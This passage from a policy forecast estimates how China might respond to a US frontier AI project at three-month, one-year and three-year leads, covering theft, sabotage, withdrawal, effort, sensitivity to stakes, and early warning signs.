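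**Theft** would tempt China most if the US had a three-year lead, but the forecast is lower for that lead than for a one-year lead. A project that had built a three-year lead would probably have had good security, because otherwise it would have lost the lead already. The figures correspond to yearly chances of 15, 25 and 20 percent.

Covert sabotage accounts for most of the probability of attack. An open military strike accounts for less than 1 percentage point at three months and about 3 points at three years. The motive for a preventive attack grows with the lead, but so does the chance that a stronger United States could defend itself or retaliate.

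Withdrawal means China stops trying to build frontier models, or accepts limits on its own programme that the United States does not share. This could happen with or without a deal. In the next table, a serious offer delivers technology in stages instead of promising benefits after the race is over.

| Lead | Chance of a serious US offer | Chance that China accepts it | Withdrawal through a deal | Withdrawal without a deal | Total |
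| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three months | 40% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| One year | 30% | 20% | 6% | 2% | 8% |
| Three years | 10% | 40% | 4% | 8% | 12% |

A deal is most likely at one year for the reason Stafford and Trager give.

This forecast gives a three-month lead a 30 percent chance, a one-year lead 55 percent and a three-year lead 15 percent. A three-year lead is the least likely because China has stayed within 14 months of the frontier and is able to copy, though AI-driven research makes such a lead easier to imagine than it was a year ago. With these weights, there is a 69 percent chance that the project makes China work harder and a 7 percent chance that China withdraws. The chance of a successful theft is 39 percent, and the chance of a serious attack is 9 percent.

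### The input that matters most

The forecast for effort depends most on the stakes. The next table shows the forecast if the project does not raise the stakes for China at all, and if it raises them twice as much as in the main forecast.

| Lead | Chance of more effort if stakes do not rise | Main forecast | If stakes rise twice as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three months | 65% | 80% | 90% |
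| One year | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| Three years | 2% | 40% | 80% |

If the stakes stayed the same, a three-year lead would halve Chinese effort, and advocates of the discouragement claim would be right about effort. If the stakes tripled, China would work about 50 percent harder than with no project. At three years, the direct effect of the gap matters almost as much as the stakes. Replacing 0.35 with 0.2 or 0.5 moves the chance of more effort to 5 or 75 percent. But the stakes also affect the chance of an attack, and Washington can change them more easily, for example by describing the project as a way to cure diseases or to dominate China. The Two Moonshots participants likewise based their response on how much they thought the winner would gain.

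China's withdrawal depends most on whether the United States offers to share its technology. If Washington were certain to make a serious offer, the chance of withdrawal would rise from 12 percent to about 45 percent at a three-year lead, and from 8 percent to about 22 percent at a one-year lead. An advocate who expects China to give up should therefore explain how the United States would bind itself to share technology once it no longer had to.

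### Early signs that the forecast is wrong

Some of these numbers would be testable within a year of the project's start.

| Observation | Change to the forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Independent tests still put China less than nine months behind | More weight on the three-month case |
| The largest Chinese training runs stop growing although chips are available | Stronger discouragement, so less effort |
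| Beijing offers to limit its own AI programme, instead of asking only for chips | Higher chance of withdrawal |
| China moves its leading researchers to secret or military sites | Higher stakes, so more effort and a higher risk of attack |
| Chinese developers release models without their usual safety tests | More corner-cutting, unless American developers did so first |

China's first reaction would be especially informative. Stalin ordered a Soviet hydrogen bomb within about four weeks of Truman's announcement, so a government that felt threatened would probably respond quickly. Suppose a forecaster initially sees a 70 percent chance that China will increase its effort, but Beijing announces no new AI programme in the first six months. If the chance of such silence is 25 percent when China is going to increase its effort and 70 percent when it is not, the forecaster should lower the estimate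 to about 45 percent. The drop should be smaller if there are signs of a secret programme, such as unexplained purchases of chips or electricity.

A fall in Chinese spending would be weaker evidence, since it could be a pause between experiments or a shift of money to spying. A forecaster should conclude that China has given up only after Chinese companies have skipped at least one generation of large training runs they had enough chips for.
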